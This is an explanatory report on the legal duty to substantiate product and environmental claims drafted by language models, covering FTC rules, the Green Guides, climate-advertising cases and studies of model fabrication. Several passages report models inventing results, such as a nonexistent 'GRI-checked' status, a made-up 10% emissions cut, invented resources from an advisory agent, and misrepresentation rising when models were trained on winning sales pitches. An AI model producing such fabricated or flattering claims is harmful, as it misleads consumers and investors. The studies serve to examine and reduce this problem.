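# Substantiation duties for product and environmental claims written by language models

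## The duty to hold evidence, and claims written by language models

Substantiation is the evidence a firm holds for a factual claim it publishes. A company that advertises a ten-hour battery, or reports that its factories used a fifth less water than last year, should be able to produce the test or the meter readings behind the number. The law requires this in the United States and, in varying forms, elsewhere. A firm can breach this duty even when the claim turns out to be true.

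Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, now draft many such claims. A model composes text from statistical patterns in its training data and from material the user supplies, and it can produce a precise, plausible statement that the material does not support. Such a statement is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination. In a trial reported in *How will AI text generation and processing impact sustainability reporting?* (de Villiers, Dimes and Molinari, 2024), ChatGPT gave a fictional energy company a "GRI-checked" status, which does not exist.

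An advertiser in the United States can be liable for a true claim if it lacked enough evidence when it published the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising there, explains why in its policy statement on the subject, FTC (1984). An objective claim, meaning a statement about a product or firm that someone could show to be true or false, implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. "Reasonable basis" is the American term for the level of evidence a firm must have before publishing an objective claim. Buyers would rely less on the claim if they knew the advertiser had no evidence, so an advertiser without evidence deceives them about its support even if the claim is true. Evidence that arrives later does not erase the violation, though the FTC adds that a complaint is often inappropriate once such evidence proves the claim true.

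That concession weakens the objection that a true claim has cheated nobody. Requiring evidence also has a practical purpose, because shoppers cannot tell a tested claim from a lucky guess, and firms that are free to guess will sometimes guess wrong.

### False, misleading and unsupported claims

A label's claim that a detergent removes red wine stains at 20 degrees is false if the stains remain after a wash at that temperature.

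The claim is misleading if the stain comes out only after an overnight soak that the label does not mention. Even if every word on the label is accurate, reasonable readers will conclude that an ordinary wash is enough. That conclusion is an implied claim, a factual message that readers take from the text although the text does not state it.

If nobody at the firm had any evidence about wine stains at 20 degrees when the label went to print, the claim was unsupported on the day of publication, even if a laboratory gets the stain out a month later. The timing of the evidence matters only for this last failure, where the starting point is what the firm had before it published. In a case about falsity, a firm can defend itself with a test it ran last week, because the date of the evidence doesn't affect its admissibility, according to a footnote in the FTC's statement. One sentence can fail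 in more than one of these ways.

The distinction between false and unsubstantiated claims matters particularly for text written by language models. A model trained on thousands of detergent labels will often write a claim that happens to be true of the next detergent but has no support in the firm's evidence file, meaning the tests, certificates, data and calculations the firm can produce for its claims. Someone who checks only whether the claim is true will pass it. A low rate of factual errors in a model's drafts is therefore some reassurance that its claims are true, but much less that the firm can substantiate them.

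The law requires no evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable people do not treat it as fact, such as "the freshest wash in the world". *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, models its measure of promotional language in sustainability reports on this legal concept and calls the result "fluff".

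Environmental language is hard to classify here because much of it sounds empty, yet buyers may take it as information. A generic environmental claim is a broad term, such as "eco-friendly", used without a stated, specific meaning. Greenwashing is the wider practice of making a product or firm look better for the environment than the facts support. It can happen without intent to deceive or a human author. The University of Auckland's *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (2026) describes ChatGPT reports that were both greenwashed and believable.

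### Where models draft these claims

Regulated claims appear in advertisements, on product pages, on labels and in sustainability reports. Language models are used more widely in some of these places than in others, and with very different amounts of product information.

Product pages account for the largest raw numbers. Amazon's *Product listings with gen AI* describes a tool that takes a few words, an image or a web address from the seller and returns a title, bullet points and a description. By Amazon's count, independent sellers created more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025. One seller, a gift company with over a thousand listings, redid its whole catalogue in hours, which would have taken weeks by hand. At that pace, nobody can spend long on the evidence for any single page. The tool also draws on customer insights and shopping data, which are a guide to what sells,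 but neither these nor a photograph of a bottle can establish how much of the plastic is recycled.

Other systems give the model more information. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a program that writes advertising copy for an e-commerce site. It retrieves current product data and places it in the model's instructions, then uses fixed rules and another model to check the output. This should reduce invented claims, but it does not substantiate the copy, because a catalogue entry reading "recycled: yes" is itself only a claim, and somebody still has to hold the certificate. Models are already given a wide range of e-commerce writing work. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), by Liang, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com, presents a test of 3,861 requests from 69 real e-commerce writing tasks, including product content, recommendations,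 customer service and delivery messages.

Using AI to create content is very common among marketers, but less so across business as a whole. *Marketing Has an AI Problem*, by Moorman, Michel and Romola, reports on a survey of 308 senior marketing leaders in which content creation was the most common use of AI, at 73.9%. The survey ran in January 2026, according to *CMOs Face Headwinds Even as Marketing Value and AI Impact Grow*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Official statistics in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* show that 20% of EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, and about 9% used it to generate text, speech or code. The survey and the EU statistics are compatible, because companies whose senior marketers answer such surveys differ greatly from the average European business.

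Both of those rely on what firms report about themselves. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a statistical method to estimate how much of the text in 537,413 corporate press releases a model had written or substantially changed. The share was about 24% on the distribution service Newswire, where it held steady through September 2024, and about 16% on another, PRNewswire. The method also produced an estimate of 2 to 3% for the period before ChatGPT existed, which gives a sense of its error. Use may have levelled off, or newer models' writing may have become harder to detect.

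Sustainability reports are the most recent addition. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2025) surveyed 496 executives and senior professionals at companies that report, or will report, under the EU's sustainability reporting directive or the international ISSB standards. Use of AI for this reporting had risen from 11% to 28% in a year, and drafting or summarising disclosures was among the most common purposes. For every purpose PwC asked about, many more companies were exploring or piloting a tool than used one routinely.

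An advertiser can drop a claim it is unsure of, but much sustainability reporting is compulsory, so leaving information out of a report may also be a breach. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) describes companies using models at two stages of British and European reporting. The models first sort raw material, such as customer complaints, contacts with campaign groups and records of donations, and then turn it into a first draft. An error can therefore enter during sorting, before any text is written. Some reports also go through assurance, in which an independent practitioner examines the report and states a conclusion. Product pages normally get no such examination.

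All these figures are counts of firms, listings or words rather than factual claims, and the number of machine-drafted claims now presented to consumers and investors is unknown.

### Claims by a model and claims about AI

A claim written by a language model is different from a claim a firm makes about its own AI. "Our washing machine uses AI to save water" is a claim about AI even if a copywriter wrote it, while "removes red wine at 20 degrees" is a claim about detergent even if a model wrote it. The two categories overlap when a model drafts a claim about the firm's AI. Claims about AI have their own credibility problem. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) finds that firms disclose far more about AI in corporate filings than they did before 2023, while the share of AI passages that report AI in actual use has fallen from about one in four to one in seven. Evidence for a claim about AI use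 would consist of records of a working system. Evidence for a claim about detergent has to concern the detergent, and must show the same thing whether a person or a model wrote the claim.

Disclosing that a model wrote or illustrated an advertisement does not make its claims truthful or substantiated, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb argues in *AI-Generated Advertising*. Most of its examples are visual. For instance, an advertiser who uses generated footage to exaggerate a product's performance misleads viewers about the product, even if the footage is labeled "AI-generated content".

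### Who holds which information

Up to three businesses are involved in a claim drafted by a language model. The deploying firm uses the model to draft claims and publishes them as its own. The vendor sells the writing or reporting tool. The model developer trains the language model that the tool uses. One company may fill two of these roles. Chain Store Age reports that Amazon built Enhance My Listing, a feature that proposes titles, descriptions and missing details for product pages, on Bedrock, its own generative AI platform. Amazon is therefore the seller's vendor and also supplies the platform beneath the tool. A firm whose staff type requests directly into ChatGPT has no separate vendor.

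The deploying firm has the evidence file, or knows that there isn't one. It also decides what to publish and where. It usually doesn't know why the model wrote a given sentence or how often the model invents test results. Sometimes it doesn't know that a model was involved, because, as Chiu notes, employees use public chatbots without any official policy. Chiu's analysis still starts with the reporting firm, which can face action from regulators and investors over a misstatement in its report even if a model generated it.

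A vendor knows what instructions its tool adds to a customer's request, what data the tool retrieves and what checks run afterwards. A vendor with many customers may also notice a recurring error that a single customer would take for an accident. It sees a customer's test reports only if the customer uploads them. Chiu describes firms that deploy models as dependent on vendors' communications and continuing support, because a model's performance and faults are hard to determine from outside.

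The developer is best placed to know how the model came to behave as it does, including what went into the training data and how the model scored on tests for fabrication. Chiu counts only a handful of major developers and says they know better than others how their systems work. But developers know nothing about a particular bottle of detergent, and they usually don't learn which sentences a customer published.

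Some vendors sell "zero retention" subscriptions, under which they do not keep what the customer shares. This protects trade secrets, but if the deploying firm does not save its own requests and drafts either, there may be no way to establish later what material the model received.

### A detergent maker's draft

A hypothetical detergent maker buys a writing tool from a vendor, and the tool runs on another company's language model. The maker wants copy for its label, product page and sustainability report. Its evidence file contains a record that the bottle, excluding the cap, is 50% recycled plastic by weight, and a 2025 study that found emissions per wash were 12% lower than with the firm's 2022 formula. The study covered only manufacturing. The firm has never tested whether the product biodegrades. The model's draft includes five phrases.

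| Phrase in the draft | What the evidence file holds |
|---|---|
| "eco-friendly" | The bottle record and the emissions study; nothing on the product's overall effect on the environment |
| "made from recycled plastic" | 50% recycled plastic by weight, cap excluded |
| "cuts carbon emissions by 12%" | 12% lower emissions per wash than the 2022 formula, at the manufacturing stage alone |
| "tests show it biodegrades in 28 days" | No biodegradability test |
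| "carbon neutral by 2030" | Nothing |

The recycled-plastic and emissions phrases are each based on a real document but omit its limits. The recycled-plastic phrase doesn't mention the other half of the bottle or the cap. The emissions phrase doesn't say which stage of the product's life the 12% covers or what it is compared with, so a reader could take it to include the hot water used in the wash, or to mean 12% less than a rival brand.

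The maker has no document to support the biodegradability phrase. The phrase makes two factual claims, one about the detergent and one about the existence of tests, and the maker knows that its own file contains no tests. The number looks authoritative because standard laboratory tests of ready biodegradability run for 28 days, so it appears often in writing about detergents and a model can easily reproduce it. The detergent may break down in that time, but nobody at the firm has any means of knowing whether it does.

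## How language models produce unsupported claims

The model produced the detergent maker's nonexistent 28-day test by the same process as the accurate phrases around it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible token, given the instructions, any documents the user has supplied and the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. The developer set these probabilities by training the model to predict a very large amount of existing text, then adjusted them so that people would find the answers helpful.

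Including the evidence file in the request makes a model more likely to write sentences that agree with the file. The model can still write sentences that don't agree with it, because no step compares a finished sentence with the file. A firm that wants this check has to add it, using detection tools or human reviewers.

### From source to draft

Language models make some unsupported claims because users ask for information they haven't supplied. De Villiers and colleagues got their "GRI-checked" energy company by asking ChatGPT for a 500-word chief executive's report with "qualitative and quantitative data", specific performance indicators and a reference to recognised initiatives such as the GRI, which sets standards for sustainability reporting. They supplied no data, so the model could only meet the request by making things up. The company was fictional, so nobody was harmed, but an employee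 who pastes in a half-empty spreadsheet and asks for "our key sustainability figures" is making much the same request for a real company.

A language model can turn a plan into an achievement by changing one or two words. Suppose a spreadsheet lists heat pumps for twelve factories under "2027 programme". Both "we will install heat pumps at twelve factories" and "we have installed heat pumps at twelve factories" would look normal in a sustainability report, but a model instructed to highlight progress is more likely to write the second. A reader without the spreadsheet would have no reason to doubt it.

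Models tend to drop qualifications when they shorten a text, because a sentence is usually still grammatical without them. The detergent maker's draft lost the limits of the emissions study this way. Other changes are just as small. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the distortions that model-written summaries often contain, and adds that these are hard to detect reliably.

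The tone probably comes largely from the training text. Altiorem's *What do sustainability disclosures disclose?* summarises the research behind the "fluff" measure described on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fluff makes up around 27% of the text of corporate sustainability reports, while about 13% of sentences are quantitative and only 7% are negative. A model trained on such reports will rarely include bad news unless asked. De Villiers and colleagues suggest this may be why their fictional chief executive had almost nothing negative to report, though they note that OpenAI has not revealed what it trained ChatGPT on. Much promotional language needs no evidence in itself, but a cheerful draft also leaves out unfavourable facts, and a one-sided selection of true statements can imply a claim that no document supports.

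Firms may make this worse by training models on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics. GPT-4o-mini simulated customers with 20 different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches and, in a second variant, also on the customers' comments. Another model compared new pitches with the original product descriptions.

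Misrepresentation became more common in every case, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43% after training on winners, and to 1.27% when the training included comments. Llama's rose from 2.28% to 2.41% and 2.60%, respectively. The largest increase is 57% in relative terms but only about one extra pitch in 200, or some 5,000 pages in a catalogue of a million. Misrepresentation is less closely connected with sales than the paper's title suggests. The Qwen model with the largest rise in misrepresentation won hardly any more customers than before. Llama did win more, and when El and Zou showed people pairs of descriptions, the participants preferred the comment-trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases.

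### Rewriting the climate disclosures of 100 companies

*Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how a model alters a firm's own statements. The study used companies' answers to the annual questionnaire from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects climate information from companies and names the best performers on an "A List". The researchers randomly selected 100 European companies that had described their emissions targets and progress in 2022 and were not on the A List. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024, rewrite each company's answer in three ways.

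The prompt included the company's goal of being on the A List and instructions to add specificity, clarity, completeness and depth, with tangible actions and measurable progress. It also included an explicit instruction to "greenwash the response". The first version had no other constraints. The second had to avoid presenting planned actions as completed or targets as results, and the third also had to keep to the original word count.

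GPT-4o-mini was also the judge. It rated each answer from 1 to 5, with one top-scoring answer as a guide. In a separate test, it compared each answer with a sample of others and picked the better one.

| Version | Average rating (1 to 5) | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 2.96 | 48.2% |
| Rewritten, no constraints | 3.59 (+0.63) | 61.8% |
| Rewritten, accuracy constraint | 3.52 (+0.56) | 58.7% |
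| Rewritten, accuracy and length constraints | 3.20 (+0.24) | 50.8% |

Weak answers gained most. Some that began with a rating between 1 and 2 rose by about two points, while few answers of any kind ended up much above 4. Chuang and colleagues sorted the changes into five types, roughly from the smallest to the largest:

1. corrections to grammar, spelling and wording, especially for companies from countries where English is not the main language;
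2. stronger wording with the same meaning, such as "strongly committed";
3. green buzzwords, such as "environmental stewardship", with no plan, target or action attached;
4. vague, unspecified plans for reaching a target that the company had stated;
5. invented information, mostly about targets the company had supposedly met.

Only the last type is invention in the obvious sense, but the fourth can also leave a firm without substantiation. A company that says it has measures in place to reach its target needs to have those measures, even if it describes them only vaguely.

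One company had written, in rough English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigerant gas in its coolers to lower its Scope 2 emissions, the category for purchased energy. In the unconstrained rewrite, the model added that the company had already reduced its consumption by 10%, although the company had reported no reduction. With the accuracy constraint, the model omitted the 10% but added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies" and optimising its processes, neither of which the original answer mentioned. Someone checking only the numbers would have missed these additions. The shortest rewrite stayed close to what the company had written. All three kept the reference to Scope 2, although refrigerant leaks ordinarily count as direct emissions, or Scope 1, so the model may have preserved a mistake.

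The paper contradicts itself on how well the accuracy instruction worked. It states that only the first four types of change appeared under the accuracy constraint, but then reports many fabricated claims in several of those same rewrites, especially percentage cuts in emissions and descriptions of actions. The second statement is more specific and agrees with the paper's conclusion, so the instruction evidently failed some of the time. A failure rate can't be calculated from "several" out of 100. The word limit caused a separate problem, since some of the shorter rewrites dropped useful information to make room for platitudes.

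The judge had only the text, so it could not check whether a 10% cut had happened. A fairer test is how much its scores rise when only the phrasing improves. Chuang and colleagues use the rewrites with both constraints as a rough proxy for this, because they contained the fewest inventions. Those rewrites had small average gains. Even without constraints, only 7% of answers gained 1.5 points or more, and none rose from 1 to 4. Longer rewrites tended to score higher, but repeating a company's answer twice did not raise its rating, so length alone does not explain the higher scores.

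On that basis Chuang and colleagues call the judge quite robust. Their other measure gives less support for this. A List companies don't score far above the rest, so a modest gain can close most of the gap. On a distance measure that is zero when two sets of scores coincide, the ratings of ordinary companies started 0.17 away from those of the A List. The distance fell to 0.02 after unconstrained rewriting and to 0.11 after rewriting with both constraints. The comparison method, which Chuang and colleagues prefer, preserved more of the gap, with the distance falling from 0.24 to 0.08 without constraints and to 0.18 with both. Some of the gains in the table may also reflect models' tendency to favour their own output, since the same model was both writer and judge. Liu and colleagues ignored each model's verdict on its own summaries for this reason.

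The experiment is weak evidence of how often a model exaggerates in normal use, because the prompt asked for greenwashing. A marketing department might well ask for "a stronger version", but few would ask for both exaggeration and accuracy in the same request, and a model cannot fully follow both instructions. The results also come from one small model from 2024 and one region's answers to one set of questions. They are much better evidence of which kinds of unsupported claim to look for.

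### Sustainability statements by students and ChatGPT

Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers, two of the researchers behind the fictional energy company, later ran an experiment that did not ask for greenwashing. According to the University of Auckland, postgraduate business students used ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to accompany a sustainability report for an imaginary forestry company in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand. They were told to improve the text with repeated prompts and document what they did. The researchers mixed the results with three real corporate reports. Other students, who did not know which were which, then answered questions about each one, such as how credible the statement was and whether they would invest in the company.

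The students preferred ChatGPT's statements, although they had studied sustainability reporting and knew what greenwashing was. Software that detects greenwashing found more of it in ChatGPT's statements than in the real reports. The experiment appeared in the journal *Business Strategy and the Environment* as *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*.

Part of the difference between the real and generated statements comes from the experiment's design. The real companies had problems they had to admit, as de Villiers points out, while an imaginary forestry company has none. Three real reports are also a narrow basis for comparison. The experiment does show that ChatGPT wrote greenwashed text when asked for an ordinary corporate statement, which Chuang and colleagues' prompt could not have shown.

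Statements that students had edited were as greenwashed as unedited ChatGPT output, but the experiment tested only light editing for style. De Villiers says the students "took the first output they got" and did little more, and the paper's abstract describes participants as "doing little to mitigate" the greenwashing. The students also had no meter readings or certificates to check the text against, because the company did not exist. An employee who holds the evidence file can delete a figure that isn't in it, and the experiment did not test that kind of editing. The result therefore gives limited support to the inference in the university's article that human intervention may do little to help.

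Another group of readers was less impressed by machine-written reports. In *How Stakeholders Perceive Generative AI in Sustainability Reports*, Brune and Hinsberger (2026) describe an online experiment in which 96 participants in Germany found fully automated reports significantly less credible than human-written ones. Reports that people and AI had produced together were as credible as the human-written ones. Dimes acknowledges that the Auckland students had nothing at stake, though she thinks a master's student in this field differs little from a junior analyst. Neither experiment gives reason to treat a report's credibility as a sign that its claims are supported. The Auckland students could not see which figures came from a record, and people who read a published report usually can't either.

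### An adviser that passed over its own database

Giving a model good sources does not guarantee that it will use them. *Algorithmic greenwashing*, an opinion article on the sustainability news site Trellis, describes an AI agent meant to help companies deal with their effects on nature. The article's contributors lead a biodiversity working group at the Global Compact, a United Nations programme for responsible business. They gave the agent a structured database of more than 1,000 resources and tested it with public data from real companies.

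The main example is "James", a composite character who runs operations at a 300-employee food processor in Kenya. A large customer has sent James a questionnaire about biodiversity and hinted that suppliers who can't answer it may lose their contracts. The agent drafted answers in standard corporate sustainability language without first asking what data the company collected. James could have sent these answers without assessing anything, and his customer could not have told them apart from answers that reflected real progress. In other tests the agent invented resources that did not exist.

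The contributors blame training on decades of corporate sustainability text, together with training to be helpful. That fits the figures on fluff, but they did not test it against other explanations, such as a search function that failed to find the right entries, and they give no error counts. Their account of what helped is more useful. They made the agent begin with five or six questions about sector, location, budget and the like, and used the answers to cut the database from about 1,000 resources to between 30 and 50 before the model wrote anything. They also barred it from telling a company that it complied with a standard or was "on track". They warn that this restriction had to be repeated because the model's training to be helpful tends to weaken it.

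### How faithful current models are

ChatGPT in 2023 and GPT-4o-mini in 2024 were much weaker than today's models, so evidence of their failures might be out of date. The closest recent evidence comes from tests in which a model summarises a document it has been given. Summarising is easier than writing an advertisement, because the document contains everything the model needs and the summary doesn't have to persuade anyone.

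Vectara, a company that sells AI search and fact-checking tools, publicly ranks models on how well they summarize articles without adding unsupported claims. It relaunched the ranking in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara prompts each model to summarize an article using only the information in it and to infer nothing. Its detection software then scores each summary, and Vectara publishes the share that fail.

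At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, had the lowest failure rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all failed more than 10% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, failed 13.6% of the time. Choosing the most powerful model therefore does not protect against fabrication. Failure rates were also higher for long and technically complex documents, which include most life-cycle studies and emissions inventories.

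These percentages count whole summaries, so they overstate the share of individual sentences that are wrong. They also depend on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara researchers, says that automatic methods still struggle to identify fabrications accurately. Vectara also sells the detector it uses for the ranking, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

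In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main type of failure for all three models. Adding a system that looked up related facts in a database of medical research raised the automatic faithfulness score by about 0.013, a statistically significant but tiny improvement.

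Liu and colleagues compared summaries written by people with those of five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5). The source material ranged from news articles and recorded academic talks to European Union legislation. Three people assessed each summary without knowing who or what had written it, and ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. Asking the models to reason step by step or to correct their own drafts did not remove the human lead in faithfulness. A manager who judges a draft by how well it reads is therefore relying on a quality for which two of these models already outscore people.

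Liu and colleagues also checked individual statements against outside sources such as web pages, and human summaries scored higher than the models' summaries by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. This check measures whether statements are true rather than whether the source documents support them, so their supplementary test against the source documents alone is closer to the legal question. In that test, human summaries scored below the models' average only for popular science, where the instructions had invited writers to explain technical terms.

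Models newer than the one Chuang and colleagues tested were therefore still making the kinds of error they described, at least through the spring of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. All of the recent tests asked for plain summaries, and none repeated the request to make a company look greener. They do not show whether the earlier numbers still hold, or how often a current model would report a target as an achievement when a firm asks for more impressive copy.

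## Which statements need evidence

Under United States law, a firm needs evidence for any factual claim, stated or implied, that a reasonable reader would take from its machine-written product pages or sustainability reports. It doesn't need evidence for puffery.

### How readers turn words into claims

Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. Because the advertisements stressed calcium, viewers could conclude that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this implied claim was deceptive.

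The same words can be a claim in one place and puffery in another, depending on the net impression, which is the message that words, pictures and layout convey together. *It Isn't Easy Being Green* (Greenbaum, 2026), a lawyer's talk on environmental advertising, gives the example of a company called Boxed Water Is Better. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, treated "Boxed Water is Better" as puffery when it stood alone on the carton as a brand name. When the company used the phrase in a specific comparison, the NAD treated it as a claim and wanted the company to make clear that it was comparing its cartons only with premium water bottles, which use more plastic.

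Courts disagree about whether a reasonable buyer would look up what a claim means. In 2024, a court dismissed a suit over the words "carbon neutral" on Evian water because anyone unsure of the meaning could have looked it up on the company's website. The same year, another court held in a case about "Target Clean" products that shoppers had no obligation to look for a definition. A firm that puts the limits of a claim on a separate web page is relying on courts to take the first view.

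A misleading message is unlawful only if it is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. Leaving something out can also mislead, but an advertiser need not mention every drawback of its product. If a detergent label says the product removes wine stains, it misleads by omitting that the stains must soak overnight. A label reading only "laundry detergent, two litres" could leave out the soak without misleading anyone about stains, which lawyers call a pure omission.

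### The Green Guides

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims*, or Green Guides, explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to environmental claims. The Guides are not binding, so to act against a company that ignores them, the FTC still has to prove that the advertisement was deceptive.

Some states give the Guides more force. Under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, courts must give them "due consideration and weight". California has its own, stricter standard for "recyclable". Following the Guides isn't a complete defence. According to Greenbaum, sixteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to Amazon and other technology companies in September 2025 to challenge renewable energy claims that the Guides permit, and said the Guides did not bind them.

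In the Guides, the FTC advises companies against making broad environmental claims without qualification. It considers that such claims probably convey "specific and far-reaching environmental benefits" and no negative impact. A company that writes "eco-friendly" on a bottle would therefore need evidence for all the benefits that reasonable buyers might read into the word, and the FTC thinks it highly unlikely that any company has this. Stating the share of recycled plastic in the bottle is safer, because it is a single claim that one document can support.

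The FTC last revised the Guides in 2012. It began a review in 2022, but Greenbaum reports that the review had stalled by February 2026. The Guides do not cover "sustainable" or define some terms that companies now use, such as "net zero" and "regenerative agriculture". A model trained on recent corporate reports is likely to use these terms often.

Courts have had to decide for themselves how to treat words like "sustainable". In 2022 one court allowed a case over Aldi's "sustainable" salmon to continue because the word communicated some sort of benefit and so was not puffery. In 2023 another dismissed a case over H&M clothes advertised as a "more sustainable" choice, reasoning that "more" only communicated an improvement. On this reasoning, a comparison can be easier to defend than the plain adjective because it claims less. It is still a claim, though, and the firm needs to know what its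 product is more sustainable than.

### Oil company advertising in the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia sued Exxon Mobil, Shell, BP and Chevron in 2020. It alleges that they first spread doubt about climate science and later made themselves and their fuels look greener than they were.

One of the District's examples is a BP advertisement called "Rise and Shine", which praised a solar project and then recommended "our cleaner-burning natural gas" for rainy days. The District says solar energy made up only about 0.4% of BP's annual capital spending. It also objects that "cleaner-burning" leaves out the emissions from producing and transporting the gas.

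BP asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the word "burning" made the limits of the claim plain and that people who know about climate change cannot be misled by an oil company's green advertising. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in her April 2025 *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. She reasoned that most consumers may not distinguish between emissions from burning and other emissions, and that a reasonable person can worry about climate change and still believe, because of an advertisement, that BP does more good than harm.

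Williams did dismiss the claim about Invigorate, a gasoline additive that BP advertised as better than "ordinary fuels" with problems like "increased emissions". BP's full statement was about protecting engines from deposits, and the judge found that a reasonable consumer would read it that way. Both BP claims were comparisons, but only here could a reader tell what the comparison covered. The order doesn't settle whether BP deceived anyone, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

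In December 2026 the FTC filed an amicus brief (a submission by someone who is not a party to the case) supporting the companies, as Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception Case* (2026) reports. The FTC's *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* classifies the companies' corporate reputation, sustainability and brand identity advertisements as puffery. The FTC also defends their "cleaner" and "greener" product claims as appropriately qualified, and cites the H&M ruling in that part of the brief.

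The FTC and the District also disagree about which statements count toward the net impression. The FTC would count only statements that a consumer sees together, not a company's messages added up over many years. The District relies on *Earth Island v. Coca-Cola*, in which the D.C. Court of Appeals held in 2024 that a series of statements can mislead in combination even if no single one does. The court also warned against combining isolated statements taken out of context, so the two positions are not complete opposites.

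The FTC says the District has alleged only a pure omission. The District answers that the companies presented their fuels as part of the solution to climate change and left out that using them contributes to it. It says it isn't demanding a climate warning in every fuel advertisement. On materiality, the District argues that people who understood the full effect of these fuels would probably have bought less of them. The FTC calls this speculation about what consumers "might" have done.

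The FTC maintains that the District's theory departs from the Green Guides. The FTC's brief is consistent with the Guides in principle, since they warn against unqualified claims for products, and the brief defends qualified product claims and general statements about companies. Real advertisements don't separate claims about products from claims about companies. "Rise and Shine" promoted BP's solar investments and its gas in the same few lines, and Williams thought a buyer might conclude that buying the gas supported climate-friendly projects. In 2022 the FTC charged the retailer Kohl's with misleading buyers through the phrases "environmentally friendly" and "help the planet". "Help the planet" is as vague as many corporate slogans, but Kohl's had used it to describe particular textiles.

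The court will give the brief some weight, because District law also directs courts to consider the FTC's interpretation of what is deceptive. But the brief does not cite *Earth Island*, a decision by the District's highest court that the trial judge must follow. The parties were still exchanging evidence when the FTC filed, with a conference due on 5 January 2027. For now, a company advertising in the District would be unwise to rely on the FTC's broad view of puffery.

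### The New York ruling

In January 2025, trial judge Anar Patel dismissed a similar case that New York City had brought against Exxon Mobil, BP and Shell. The city had argued both that its residents were sensitive to the link between fossil fuels and climate change and that the companies had duped them by failing to disclose that link. Patel wrote that the city "cannot have it both ways", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025).

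An appeals court upheld the dismissal of *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp* on 8 October 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the case. The first part of the case concerned the advertised benefits of three lines of gasoline. The court found it implausible that even the least sophisticated consumer would expect to drive on them without producing significant emissions. It also rejected the city's argument that the companies should have stated how much the gasoline reduced emissions.

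The second part concerned statements about the companies' clean energy investments and the climate benefits of natural gas. The court held that the city's consumer protection law did not cover these statements because the companies had not made them in connection with the sale of consumer goods or services.

Neither of these grounds is puffery. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt Oil Companies' Emissions Claims Were Misleading* (2026) reports that one of the appeal judges, David Friedman, asked at the April hearing why the statements weren't "really puffery", but the ruling as summarised does not depend on the answer. The court also described the city's law as narrower than those of other places, so the decision helps companies elsewhere less than the result suggests, although the FTC cites it in its discussion of omissions.

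The reasoning about gasoline also depends on common knowledge. Drivers know that burning gasoline causes emissions, so an advertiser can hardly persuade them that it doesn't. They are much less likely to know whether one gasoline is noticeably cleaner than another, so the city's argument about the missing figures seems stronger than the court allowed. Shoppers know even less about whether a detergent biodegrades, because they can't tell from using it, so they can't rely on common knowledge to recognize a false answer.

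### Claims that nobody intended

A model can add an implied claim without stating anything false. Suppose the detergent maker asks for a livelier product page, and the model adds "phosphate-free". The detergent contains no phosphates, so an employee who compares the draft with the recipe will approve it. But readers may infer that other detergents contain phosphates and that this one is better for rivers. If competing detergents are phosphate-free too, the page has implied an advantage that doesn't exist.

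Placement can also turn a slogan into a claim that needs evidence. If a model puts "a cleaner wash for a cleaner planet" directly above the figure for recycled plastic in the bottle, readers may think the bottle makes the whole product better for the environment, although the figure is only about plastic. Without the figure below it, the slogan might have passed as puffery.

Firms need evidence for the claims their advertisements imply, even if no one meant to make them. In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC accepts that firms are unlikely to hold evidence for implied claims they don't believe they are making, but it still expects them to know how people could reasonably read their advertisements and to have evidence for those readings before publication. A buyer who chooses a detergent for an advantage over its rivals that it doesn't have loses just as much if the implication was an accident.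 A rule that depended on intent would also reward firms for not reading their drafts carefully.

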